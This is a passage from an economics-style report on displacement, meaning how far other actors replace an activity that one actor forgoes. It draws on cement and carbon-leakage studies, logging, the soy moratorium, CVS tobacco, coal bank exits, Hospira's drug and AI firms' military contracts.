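Knowing that there are only two or three competitors isn't enough to predict whether they will do more or less of the activity when one actor holds back. That depends on how demand behaves, whether the firms are equal, and what they choose first.

### Cement

The American cement industry is a real case with few firms in each market. Cement is cheap for its weight, so about three quarters of what American plants make travels less than 110 miles. Moving it by ship costs much less than by land, which exposes coastal markets to foreign producers. In *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (2016), Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan estimated a model of this industry and simulated a charge on carbon emissions. In a 2013 working paper version, each market they studied had between one and five American firms. Imports supplied 65% of the cement in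 Seattle in 2006, 35% in Florida, and none in Dallas or St Louis.

Each year, the American firms in the model choose quantities as Cournot's firms do, and they can also build or close capacity and enter or leave the market. Importers supply more when the price rises. Only the American firms pay for their emissions, so a government imposes the restraint on all of them together.

In the 2013 simulations, a charge below $15 per ton of carbon dioxide has almost no effect on the price of cement if firms can't change their capacity. Many plants were running at full capacity and earning well above their costs, so they could pay the charge and keep producing. When firms can close plants, the price rises even at low charges and importers gain much more market share. Few new American plants open to replace those that close. Between 1980 and 2006, 12 opened and 51 closed.

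Fowlie and colleagues show the displacement in charts and don't give a single rate, but their elasticities allow a rough estimate. They estimated 2.02 for demand and 2.5 for the supply of imports. By the formula for a market with many sellers, importers would replace about 45% of a small cut by all the American firms in Seattle, 30% in Florida, and nothing in St Louis. These figures depend heavily on the demand elasticity. The working paper also cites a value of only 0.16 for the south-western United States, which would raise the Seattle rate to 91%.

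Restraint in a concentrated industry can also do economic harm apart from displacement. The firms were already producing less than would be best for buyers, so losing another ton of output does more damage than in a competitive market. According to *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the published study, if a ton of carbon dioxide does $45 of damage, the best charge is $15 inland and $5 on the coast. Inland markets are largely sheltered from imports, so the low charge there mostly reflects the firms' market power. Taxing the carbon in imports as well would raise the best charge on the coast to $25.

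With that import tax, foreign emissions fall below their original level, so displacement is negative. The working paper attributes this partly to its assumption that importers pass the whole tax on to their customers, while American firms absorb some of theirs.

How far the market extends matters as much as the number of firms inside it. In a report for California, *Measuring Leakage Risk* (2016), Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan cite an estimate by Aldy and Pizer that only about a sixth of the production American manufacturers lose to a carbon price moves abroad. They also cite estimates for food processing in California alone, where the share of lost production that would move to other states ranges from 57% for processed cheese to 76% for wet corn. A Californian cheese maker has few rivals nearby, but its customers can easily buy cheese from Wisconsin.

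### When the first arrival matters

The amount of the activity matters less when the harm or benefit begins as soon as anyone succeeds. If the order in which actors will succeed is known and nobody else changes plans, as in the earlier example of two AI labs, a leader that delays by d months postpones the first success by d months or by its lead over the next actor, whichever is smaller, while a follower that halts does not postpone it.

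With a third lab in that example, the leader would reach the capability in January, its nearest rival in May, and the third lab in August. If only the rival delays by a year, the capability still first arrives in January. If only the leader delays by a year, it arrives in May, four months later. If both do, it arrives in August, so the rival's delay adds three months when the leader also delays, though it has no effect alone.

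In practice nobody knows the order for certain, so any actor might have been the first. The simplest model gives each actor the same chance of success every month, regardless of how long it has been working or how the others fare. If each actor would take 12 months on average, the first of n actors succeeds after an average of 12/n months. With three actors that is 4 months, and removing one raises it to 6. With ten actors it is 1.2 months, and removing one adds only about four days.

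With ten actors, the benefit of one actor's restraint is small because another actor would probably have come first anyway, not because of displacement. The benefit is even smaller if rivals also speed up, as they do in some models of the AI race.

A temporary pause delays the first arrival less than a permanent exit does. If one of the three actors stops for six months and then resumes, the expected first arrival moves from 4 months to about 5.3. The delay also depends on who stops. Suppose one actor would take 6 months on average and the other two 12 months each. The expected first arrival is then 3 months. It moves to 6 months if the fast actor exits and to 4 if one of the slow ones does.

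These gains depend on arrival times varying widely by chance. An actor that takes 12 months on average might succeed next week or in three years. Suppose instead that each of the three will succeed between month 9 and month 15, with every moment equally likely. Removing one then delays the expected first arrival from 10.5 months to 11, a gain of two weeks instead of two months. If all three are waiting for the same discovery and would succeed on the same day, removing one doesn't delay the first arrival at all.

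### When everyone has to hold back

For some actions, whether anyone takes them matters more than when. If several laboratories know how to make a dangerous virus, one publication is enough to spread the method. Suppose each actor holds back with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is then 73% for three actors (0.9³) and 35% for ten (0.9¹⁰). To raise that chance to 90%, each actor would have to hold back with a probability of about 0.97 if there are three actors, or about 0.99 if there are ten.

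One actor's restraint is therefore worth more in a small group. If that actor goes ahead, the chance that nobody does the activity is zero. If it is certain to hold back, that chance rises to 81% with two other actors and 39% with nine.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the same arithmetic to show that somebody may go ahead even if no actor is selfish. Each actor in their model wants to act only if doing so benefits everyone, but each misjudges the benefit by a random amount. The actor with the most optimistic estimate decides for the group. If the action's harm equals the typical size of the errors, a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, and at least one of four actors does so about 50% of the time.

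Bostrom and colleagues advise an actor who likes the idea to ask why the others haven't acted, and to demand a larger expected benefit as the group grows. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to them, objects that acting alone has often turned out well, and notes that they concede history doesn't support their warning. That is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it doesn't change the probabilities, which apply to good and bad actions alike.

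The weak assumption is that actors decide independently. Those who rely on the same evidence, or who watch one another, tend to decide alike. If all of them always made the same choice, the chance that everyone holds back would be 90% for any number of actors. Repeated decisions make it less likely that everyone holds back. If three actors each make a fresh, independent decision every year, the chance that all of them hold back for five years is 21%.

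People can also easily undercount the actors able to do an activity. Bostrom and colleagues recount that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it.

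## What followed when countries limited emissions or logging on their own?

Countries have limited carbon emissions and logging on their own often enough for researchers to compare forecasts of displacement with what happened. Most emissions forecasts come from simulations of the world economy, which can follow changes in fuel prices and trade together.

### Simulating the world economy

Economists call these simulations computable general equilibrium models. As Böhringer, Fischer and Rutherford explain in *Border Carbon Adjustments Revisited*, they combine real data for one year with assumptions about how people react to prices. The work has roughly five steps:

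1. Modellers take a table of what every industry in every region bought and sold in a base year, along with the carbon dioxide it emitted.
2. They assume that companies produce at the lowest possible cost and that households get as much as they can out of their income.
3. They choose elasticities, such as how easily a steelmaker can do without coal, how readily a carmaker will switch from German to Turkish steel, and how much less coal the mines produce when its price falls.
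4. They put a carbon price on some of the countries and have a computer find new prices at which supply equals demand in every market.
5. They compare emissions before and after, and calculate the displacement rate.

In these models, displacement occurs partly because world fuel prices fall, as described earlier, and partly because production moves to other countries. A carbon price raises factories' costs, so customers buy more steel or cement from countries without a carbon price.

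*The role of border carbon adjustment in unilateral climate policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) summarises a comparison of 12 such models. In the scenario, all the industrialised countries except Russia cut their emissions by 20% from the 2004 level. Weitzel and Peterson, whose institute ran one of the models, report in *Border Carbon Adjustment* (2012) that the displacement rate ranged from 5 to 19%. The range fell to 2 to 12% if the countries also charged importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. The charge didn't eliminate displacement because more of it came through fuel prices than through relocated production, and a charge on imports has little effect on fuel prices.

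In newer simulations of EU policy, Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026), in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, also found that fuel prices matter more than relocation, unless fuel producers react strongly to price and fuel users react weakly. But most models assume that fuel producers compete. If OPEC cuts its output to support the price, displacement through the oil market can shrink greatly or even become negative.

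The range is much wider with other models and smaller groups of countries. In *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) collected 25 simulation studies with leakage rates from −8% to 90% and an average of 27%. The rate was about 4.7 percentage points lower for every additional 10% of world emissions the policy covered. In one study they cite, relocation offsets 28% of the EU's cut if the EU acts without China and 3% if China joins.

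A small country inside a larger system can have a very high leakage rate. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) simulates a carbon tax in Denmark alone and estimates a rate of about 70%, mostly because of the EU's own climate policies. That is plausible, since the EU caps the total emissions of its power stations and heavy industry, and companies in other member countries can use the permits that Danish companies no longer need.

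### Imports after the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for most rich countries and none for developing countries such as China. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) tested whether the countries with targets then imported more carbon, meaning the carbon dioxide emitted abroad in making the imported goods. An earlier version of the study used data on 12 sectors and 38 countries from 1995 to 2005. Aichele and Felbermayr compared trade where only the importing country had a target with trade where both countries or neither had one. This controls for any general surge in Chinese exports, since countries without targets were buying them too.

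A binding emissions target raised a country's carbon imports from countries without one by around 8%. The carbon emitted per unit of imports also rose by about 3%.

The 8% is an increase in imports, not a displacement rate. Suppose a country imports goods that caused 100 million tons of emissions in countries without targets. An 8% increase is 8 million tons. If the country's target lowered its own emissions by 40 million tons, the displacement rate is 20%, but if it lowered them by only 10 million, the rate is 80%.

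A second test, in Felbermayr (2018), compares countries' emissions in 1995–2000 with those in 2004–2007 and also suggests a high rate of displacement. Countries that accept climate targets may differ from others in other ways, so the test also uses their ratification of the treaty on the International Criminal Court. Countries that join one treaty are more likely to join another, and joining the court shouldn't itself affect carbon emissions. Kyoto lowered emissions inside the countries with targets but had no detectable effect on their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from everything a country consumes. Taken literally, this result means that imports replaced nearly all the carbon saved at home, but with only a few dozen countries, the test could easily miss a modest fall in footprints. The targets applied to 2008–2012, so both tests describe countries still preparing to meet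 them.

### The European emissions market

Since 2005, the EU has required power stations and large factories to hold an allowance for every ton of carbon dioxide they emit. It limits the number of allowances, and companies can trade them. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, tested whether imports rose or exports fell in industries where the system imposed higher costs. They combined trade data with the system's records and tried four measures of how strict it was for each industry. They found no evidence of displacement, whether they measured trade by its value or by its carbon content.

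Multinational companies should find it easiest to move production, because they already have sites in several regions. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022) examined 1,122 of them in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, using the emissions each company reported by region between 2007 and 2014. The 261 companies covered by the EU Emissions Trading System didn't shift emissions out of Europe, even those that used a lot of energy or had sites in countries with lax climate policies. The study tracked shifts only within companies, so it would not detect emissions that moved because a European company lost customers to a foreign competitor.

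Chen and colleagues pooled the more reliable studies of emissions markets around the world and sorted them by the route that displacement might take:

| Route | Pooled result |
|---|---|
| Trade in goods | No clear effect |
| Transfers within a company or group | No clear effect overall, but Chinese companies shifted emissions to sister companies outside the local markets |
| Electricity trade between US states | Slightly more coal power outside the regulated states, and probably more gas power |
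| Investment | More investment outside the regulated area |

Electricity is the only case where forecasts and measurements largely agree. It is the same wherever it is generated, and a utility can buy it from the next state without building anything. In one simulation that Chen and colleagues cite, California's displacement rate is 45%. In the north-eastern states that share a carbon market, power companies burned less coal and imported more electricity, mainly from efficient gas plants nearby. Gas emits less carbon than coal, so the harm-weighted rate there is lower than the share of electricity generation that moved.

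The newer estimates of displacement in industry are small but above zero. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, an OECD paper on cement and steel plants in 140 countries, finds that a carbon price increase of one dollar per ton lowers a plant's emissions by 1.3% on average. By a rough calculation, trade offsets about 13% of that reduction. This is close to the 14% average for manufacturing in the OECD study described earlier, and well below what the American cement model implies for a port city such as Seattle.

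Like the study of oil taxes, these industrial studies compare countries or companies that all face the same world fuel prices, so they leave out displacement through those prices. A finding of "no leakage" in the EU market therefore means that the studies detected no shift in production. If the simulations are right that fuel prices matter more, the total leakage rate is higher than the measured one.

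### Why production stayed, and whether it will continue to

Most of the European studies cover years in which the EU gave vulnerable industries most of their allowances free. If making a ton of steel releases two tons of carbon dioxide and an allowance to emit one ton costs €80, a steelmaker that has to buy every allowance pays €160 in allowances per ton of steel, while one that gets 90% of them free pays €16. The second steelmaker still gains €80 by emitting a ton less, because it can sell the spare allowance, but it has much less reason to raise its price or leave the EU. *The Economics of Carbon Leakage Mitigation Policies* (Ambec, Esposito and Pacelli, 2024) presents a model in which free allowances can even reverse displacement, although they also encourage dirtier producers to enter the market.

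Allowances were also cheap for much of this time, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues conclude only that "modest differences in carbon prices" don't cause displacement. A low price can't be the whole explanation, though, because companies in China's local trial markets moved emissions and investment elsewhere even though an allowance cost about $5 on average. Moving to another Chinese province is presumably much easier than moving from Germany to Turkey.

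Relocating is expensive for a company that has already paid for a blast furnace or a cement kiln. It will usually keep the old plant running and build the next one abroad, so investment should move before production does. The pooled results fit this, since among French and German companies investment moved most in industries that trade a lot and need little heavy equipment. A study that ends in 2014 could easily be too early to detect displacement that appears only when the old plants wear out.

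These conditions are now changing. According to Frontier Economics (2026), a consultancy, companies have used up most of the surplus allowances, and under current rules the EU will issue no new ones from about the end of the 2030s. Between 2026 and 2034 the EU is also phasing out free allowances in industries covered by its new charge on imports, which took full effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that import at least 50 tons of the covered goods a year must declare the emissions from making them and hand over matching certificates, according to ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets. The charge protects European producers from foreign competitors at home but doesn't help them sell abroad.

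An early test came in 2021, when the EU cut free allowances for some plants more than for others. Willemaers, in *Cutting Free Allocation Cuts Emissions*, used data from 2015 to 2023 and found that the cuts reduced emissions. The plants may have become cleaner or lost orders, and only lost orders could have moved emissions abroad. The finding therefore shows that free allowances affected what companies did, but not whether the rate of displacement will rise when those allowances end.

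### Cleaner technology abroad

A carbon price also gives companies a reason to develop and buy cleaner equipment. If this makes the equipment cheaper or better, companies in countries without a carbon price may adopt it too. Even a small effect of this kind can outweigh displacement, because it applies to all of those countries' emissions.

Suppose a group of countries emits 1,000 tons and cuts 100, while the rest of the world emits 4,000. Lower fuel prices and relocated factories add 15 tons abroad. If cleaner technology also lowers emissions abroad by 1%, that removes 40 tons. Emissions abroad then fall by 25 tons overall, a displacement rate of −25%.

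Japan provides some evidence on a smaller scale. Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama limited emissions from large buildings and factories, and companies covered by these limits also reduced emissions at their sites elsewhere. Chen and colleagues attribute this to energy-saving practices spreading within the companies. It is harder to show that a carbon price in one country caused technology to spread to another, since equipment also gets cheaper for many other reasons.

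The rate of displacement can also fall without new technology, because companies that cut emissions may need more workers and machinery, which they draw away from other producers. In Elliott and Fullerton's model of the world economy, this effect can offset ordinary displacement if companies can easily replace carbon with labour and capital and consumers can't easily switch to goods without a carbon tax.

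### Logging in the American Northwest and Vietnam

From the late 1980s, the US government sold much less timber from its western forests, largely to protect the habitat of the northern spotted owl. In *Federal timber restrictions, interregional spillovers, and the impact on US softwood markets*, Wear and Murray (2004) estimated a model of the softwood market and used it to simulate the effects of the restrictions. They found that the restrictions had raised lumber prices by roughly 15% by the mid-1990s. Sawmills in the southern United States and Canada produced more, while sawmills in the western United States lost business. Timber owners in every region gained because their trees were worth more.

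As in the oil market, the higher price suggests that other producers replaced only part of the lost supply. Displacement may also have become easier over time. Murray and Wear (1998) used monthly prices in *Federal Timber Restrictions and Interregional Arbitrage in U.S. Lumber* and found that the lumber markets of the Northwest and the South became more closely linked around the time of the restrictions.

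How much displaced logging undoes a restriction depends on the restriction's purpose. Felling a pine in Georgia releases carbon, as felling a fir in Oregon does, so a shift in logging from Oregon to Georgia can cancel much of the climate benefit. The same shift can leave most of the benefit to northern spotted owls intact, because none live in Georgia.

Vietnam restricted logging too, and its forests have been growing back since 1992. Meyfroidt and Lambin (2009), in *Forest transition in Vietnam and displacement of deforestation abroad*, estimated that other countries supplied about 49 million cubic metres of wood in place of Vietnam's own between 1987 and 2006, equal to 39% of the regrowth of its forests. About half of the imported wood was illegal.

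Only part of the 39% counts as displacement here, because Meyfroidt and Lambin attribute 58% of the shift to Vietnam's restrictions and the rest to growing consumption and exports, which would have required more wood anyway. The restrictions therefore account for a shift equal to about 23% of the regrowth. The true displacement rate may differ from 23%, which is a share of the wood that grew back, not of the logging that Vietnam gave up.

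Moving an activity can also do more harm than the restraint prevents. Balmford, Ball and colleagues (2025) warn in *Time to fix the biodiversity leak* that this happens if conservation pushes farming or logging to places that have more species or produce less per hectare. Suppose a government turns one hectare of wheat, yielding eight tons, into a nature reserve, and farmers elsewhere make up 40% of the lost crop. If their land yields only three tons a hectare, they need about 1.07 hectares to grow the missing 3.2 tons. The displacement rate is then 40% measured in wheat but 107% measured in land, without counting any difference in species.

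### Brazil's Soy Moratorium

In 2006, the main soy traders in the Brazilian Amazon agreed to stop buying soy grown on newly cleared land. If only one trader had refused this soy, farmers could have sold it to another, and the displacement rate would have been close to 100%. Because a few traders controlled most purchases and acted together, farmers who cleared forest for soy had few buyers left.

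Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, used satellite data to separate the moratorium's effect from that of stricter government policy. They compared clearing before and after the moratorium began in 2006, on land suitable and unsuitable for soy, and in the Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado savanna. Some of the new government rules applied in parts of both regions, whereas the moratorium applied only in the Amazon. They estimated that it prevented 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in ten years, give or take 9,000. Traders depended on public land registries and monitoring to identify farms that had cleared forest.

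The traders didn't buy less soy. Soy production in the Amazon rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the UCSB Bren School, where Heilmayr works. Farmers planted it on land that was already clear. PROFOR, a forestry programme, argues that displacement through the soy market is therefore unlikely, but also that the moratorium contributed only modestly to the fall in Amazon deforestation. Much of the available land was cattle pasture, and when soy replaces pasture, ranchers may clear forest somewhere else. Trase's *Indirect land-use change deforestation linked to soy threatens prospects for sustainable intensification* (2020) connects soy to deforestation in this way.

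Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation in Brazil*, estimate that extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil offsets 43 to 50% of the deforestation avoided by existing and proposed soy supply-chain agreements, and that displacement to other countries offsets less than 3%. Some soy production moves abroad, but mostly to existing farmland in the United States, where farmers can grow it without clearing forest.

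### When the comparison group changes too

Displacement can make a restraint look more effective than it is. Suppose two regions would each clear 100 square kilometres of forest a year. One restricts clearing to 60, but 20 of the 40 it avoids move to the other, which now clears 120. A researcher who compares the two regions and assumes the second was unaffected would conclude that the restriction saved 60 square kilometres. It actually reduced clearing by 40 in the first region and by only 20 overall.

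If the two regions are the same size and all the displaced activity goes to the comparison region, the measured effect is (1 + D) times the cut, while the true reduction in the total is (1 − D) times the cut. At a displacement rate (D) of 50%, the measured effect is three times the true reduction. A larger comparison group reduces this error but makes displacement harder to notice, because the same 20 square kilometres spread over ten regions add only 2 square kilometres to each.

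The error can affect studies of emissions as well. A study of China's trial markets that compared regulated companies with their unregulated sister companies would overstate the policy's effect, because it would count each ton that moved between them twice, once as a fall and once as a rise. When good practice spreads, as it did in Japan, emissions in the comparison group fall too, and the policy looks weaker than it is.

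In the soy study, farmers who moved to the Cerrado would have increased clearing in the comparison region, and ranchers who moved to Amazon land unsuitable for soy would have increased it on the comparison land. Heilmayr and colleagues looked for such shifts and saw little evidence of a move to the Cerrado, and The UCSB Current's *Success in the Amazon* reports that the agreement didn't appear to push deforestation into other sectors. These findings make a large error from such shifts less likely, but they are hard to reconcile with the estimate by Villoria and colleagues. If half of the 18,000 square kilometres reappeared elsewhere in Brazil, the agreement saved about 9,000, and fewer if some of the clearing moved to the comparison land.

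In September 2025, Brazil's antitrust regulator ordered the moratorium suspended from 1 January 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Amazon Soy Moratorium*. The suspension may provide a test of whether the agreement had been pushing farmers and ranchers elsewhere. If it had, clearing in those places should slow as clearing on the Amazon's soy land increases.

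## What followed when single companies stopped?

Brazil's soy traders acted together and controlled most purchases. When a company stops alone, its competitors usually carry on, and its customers can switch to them the same day. Researchers have tracked what happened next in a few such cases.

### Smokers who lost one shop

On 3 September 2014, the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 shops. It gave up about $2 billion in annual sales, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *CVS tobacco ban*. Americans had spent $107.7 billion on tobacco in 2012, so the chain's share was under 2%. Smokers could easily buy cigarettes elsewhere, since petrol stations sold almost half of the country's cigarettes and pharmacies only 3.6%, and Rite Aid and Walmart kept selling them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why CVS decided to pull cigarettes, other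 tobacco products from its shelves*.

In *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017) used a panel of households that scan everything they buy. All of the researchers worked for CVS, which also paid for the study. Of 8,952 households that bought cigarettes in the three months before CVS stopped selling tobacco, 185 bought them only at CVS. In the following year, 31% of these stopped buying cigarettes for at least six months, compared with 19% of households that had bought only from other shops. The CVS-only households had been lighter buyers to begin with. After adjusting for this and other differences, such as income, the researchers found that the CVS-only households were 38% more likely to stop, with a margin of error from 6 to 81%.

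Even so, most of these households kept buying cigarettes. Of every 100, 31 stopped, but by the adjusted estimate about 24 would have stopped anyway. So about 76 would have kept buying, and 69 did. If those 69 bought as much as before, the displacement rate was about 90%. Another 453 households had bought cigarettes both at CVS and elsewhere, and they were no more likely to stop than households that had bought none at CVS. These 453 accounted for almost three quarters of the packs the panel bought at CVS, so the overall rate is probably closer to 100%, unless many of them cut down without stopping.

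A second comparison in the same study suggests a lower rate of replacement. Over eight months, smokers in 13 states where CVS was strong bought about five fewer packs each than expected from the trend in three states without CVS. Polinski and colleagues put this at 95 million packs, or 1% of sales. If CVS had sold 2 to 4% of the cigarettes in those states, other shops replaced 50 to 75% of the sales it gave up.

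The household result depends on a small number of people, but the state result has worse problems. A pack-a-day smoker buys about 240 packs in eight months, so five packs are 2% of the total, not 1%, and 2% is as much as CVS's entire share of national cigarette sales. The gap between the two groups of states also started near zero and widened every month, even though CVS stopped selling cigarettes on a single day. Unrelated trends in smoking could produce the same pattern.

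CVS also launched a large campaign to help people quit, so the end of its tobacco sales may not explain the whole effect. *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020), which used a national telephone survey, found about 2% more attempts to quit in counties with many CVS shops than in counties with none. It found no effect in rural areas and no change in how many smokers smoked daily.

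### Coal companies that lost their banks

Lenders are harder to replace than shops because a bank has to know a company well before it finances a mine or power station that will take decades to pay off. Coal companies therefore tend to return to the same banks. Green and Vallee (2024) estimated in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* that the banks that adopted policies against coal had previously supplied 60% of the industry's debt.

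Green and Vallee scored the policies of 82 banks by the share of coal financing each ruled out. They scored Barclays at 0.93 and the Japanese bank MUFG at 0.14. They then gave each coal company an exposure score based on the banks it had used between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed. A company that had raised half its money through a bank scoring 0.9 and half through a bank with no policy would score 0.45. Comparing companies in the same country and year removed the influence of national regulation and demand for coal.

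A company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher borrowed 20% less a year. After 2015, its coal plants were 41% more likely to close in any given year. Green and Vallee found no evidence that companies made up the loss by turning to new banks or issuing shares. Some existing lenders without a policy may have taken a larger part of joint loans, and the data on how lenders divided those loans are poor. But these lenders can't have replaced all the lost lending, because total borrowing fell.

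The number of banks that withdraw affects whether customers can replace the lost credit. Green and Vallee cite research by Sachdeva and colleagues on Operation Choke Point, a US Department of Justice campaign that pushed some banks to drop certain customers. Only a few banks were involved, and the customers replaced all of the lost credit elsewhere.

Displacement can occur through other power stations as well as other lenders, because they can replace the electricity from a closed plant. Green and Vallee's draft estimated the avoided emissions at about one billion tons by 2022, without subtracting emissions from replacement power. Because coal plants emit nearly twice as much as average power generation, Green and Vallee suggested halving the figure. In the terms used earlier, this assumes a displacement rate of 100% and a relative harm of 0.5. The published version of *Measurement and Effects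 of Bank Exit Policies* gives a reduction of 0.62 billion tons. Even this may be too high, because the study's comparison group is less exposed coal companies in the same country, which may have kept plants open to fill the gap.

Campaign groups that track 650 commercial banks reported that worldwide coal lending was rising again, according to Stand.earth's *Three Years After Glasgow*. Axios' *Global financial industry retreat from coal hasn't cut its funding* (2025) notes that demand for coal was still growing in China and India. That demand could have raised lending without any displacement, or other banks could have financed coal companies that gained business from the exposed companies. The lending totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

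Some banks have also dropped their own restrictions on coal finance. JPMorgan ended its blanket ban on dedicated finance for coal mines and coal power stations and now decides case by case, according to *Director Voting Research Note JPMorgan Chase* (2026). ESG Dive (2026) reports that, among 65 banks tracked by researchers, the number with coal policies fell from 46 to 44 in 2025. New coal lending by banks that dropped their restrictions would be a return to their own earlier business rather than displacement to other lenders.

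An announcement may also change little from the start. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* examines bank policies against mountaintop removal, a kind of coal mining that blasts away mountaintops. On average, neither the banks' lending nor the mining changed much. Other lenders therefore had little to replace, so the result is not evidence for or against displacement.

### Plants that changed owners

A company that wants to stop polluting can close a plant, clean it up or sell it. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, found that American companies under environmental pressure are especially likely to sell. When the study's measure of pressure rose by one standard deviation, the likelihood of a sale rose by 54%, compared with 9 to 31% for closures and efforts to reduce pollution.

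Duchin and colleagues followed 888 sales of polluting plants between 2000 and 2020, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Pollution at the sold plants changed no differently from pollution at unsold ones. The seller might still have cleaned up its remaining plants, or the buyer might have run its others less, so they also added up both companies' pollution and found that the total didn't fall. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that sold plants were also about as likely to survive as unsold ones.

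The displacement rate for a sale is therefore about 100%. The plants were no dirtier under the buyers, so the harm-weighted rate is also about 100%. The buyers faced less environmental pressure than the sellers, since they were more often private companies and less often covered by agencies that rate environmental performance. Many buyers already supplied the seller, bought from it or ran joint ventures with it, so the seller could keep using the plant's output. Sellers' environmental ratings rose sharply, and their risk of an enforcement action fell by about five percentage points, from an average of 7%.

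The same thing happens with carbon emissions across borders. Berg, Ma and Streitz estimate in *Out of sight, out of mind* that sales after the 2015 Paris Agreement moved assets emitting 369 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent to new owners, mainly from large European companies to less prominent ones elsewhere.

### A drug with one maker and a close substitute

In January 2011, Hospira stopped making sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that American states used in executions. Hospira was the only American manufacturer. The decision wasn't entirely its own, because its only workable plant was in Italy and the Italian authorities wanted proof that no prison would use the drug in executions, which Hospira couldn't give, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. company discontinues key death penalty drug* (2011).

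Some states first looked for the same drug abroad. According to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011), California and Arizona had bought it from England during a shortage in 2010, but the British government then refused further exports for executions. Nebraska had a supply from India that would expire in 2012, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Update on Lethal Injection* (2011).

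Changing drugs was easier. Oklahoma had already executed three prisoners with pentobarbital, a more widely available anaesthetic, before Hospira left the market. Ohio announced the same switch about a week after Hospira's decision. Texas had chosen pentobarbital for an execution planned for 5 April by 16 March, less than two months after the decision, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Decides on Substitute Execution Drug* (2011).

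No other American company replaced Hospira's thiopental, but states could continue executing prisoners with pentobarbital. Displacement was therefore low if measured in doses of thiopental, but probably high if measured in executions. Calculating a precise rate would require a count of the executions that states cancelled or postponed for lack of a drug. Pentobarbital may also have been worse for the prisoners. Opponents argued in court that nobody had shown it would prevent pain during an execution, though a federal judge sided with Oklahoma.

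### Refusing military work

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. After thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement, Google said in June 2018 that it would not renew its contract, which ran until the following March. This gave the Pentagon about nine months to find a replacement. Palantir, a data-analysis company that openly sought military work, took on a leading role and in 2024 won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. Google's departure didn't end the project, although nobody has measured whether it slowed the work. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

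In early 2026, Anthropic was willing to go on supplying its model, Claude, to the Pentagon, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Replacing Claude in daily use was slower, and the Pentagon had up to six months to phase it out.

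OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allowed all lawful uses, but OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. If those limits hold in practice, OpenAI took over Anthropic's sales but not the uses Anthropic had refused. Otherwise, Anthropic's refusal moved those uses to another supplier. The answer depends on the Pentagon's classified uses of the models, not on how many contracts changed hands.

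### What made replacement easy or hard

| What the company gave up | Share of supply | Replacement at hand | How much others took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco sales (CVS) | Under 2% | Another shop | Probably most |
| Coal loans (many banks) | Up to 60% | Another bank, after long negotiations | Little by other lenders, more by other power stations |
| Polluting plants | Varies | The buyer | About all |
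| Thiopental (Hospira) | All domestic production | Another drug | Probably most executions |
| Drone-image analysis (Google) | Unknown | Another contractor | The project continued |

A large market share makes a company's withdrawal more effective only if customers can't get what they need another way. The coal banks had a smaller market share than Hospira, yet their withdrawal seems to have had a larger effect, because a company that needs to build a power station has few substitutes for a loan.

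How hard it is to switch also explains differences within the same case. Smokers who depended on CVS were more likely to stop than other smokers, but those who already bought some cigarettes elsewhere were not. Small coal companies lost more of their borrowing than large ones, and they presumably have fewer banks to turn to. Oklahoma was already using another drug when Hospira stopped, and the Pentagon already had agreements with several of Anthropic's competitors.

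How easily new suppliers can enter a market matters less when existing ones have room to grow. When CVS stopped selling tobacco, existing petrol stations could serve its customers, so no new ones had to open. Ease of entry matters more when most existing suppliers leave together, as the banks that lent to coal companies did, because a newcomer then has to learn the business and build relationships with borrowers.

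When a company sells a working plant, the buyer gets the plant and its customers, so it needs no spare capacity and no time to build any. Closing the plant would at least force competitors to find the capacity to replace it.

### Fuel that Shell only resells

The environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell in the Netherlands, and in 2021 a lower court ordered the company to cut its emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to reduce emissions but found no scientific consensus on what percentage an oil and gas company should cut.

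The court also held that an order covering customers' emissions would be ineffective. Shell resells some fuel that it buys from other companies. It could meet the target by ending those sales, and competitors could then take them over, as Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024) explains.

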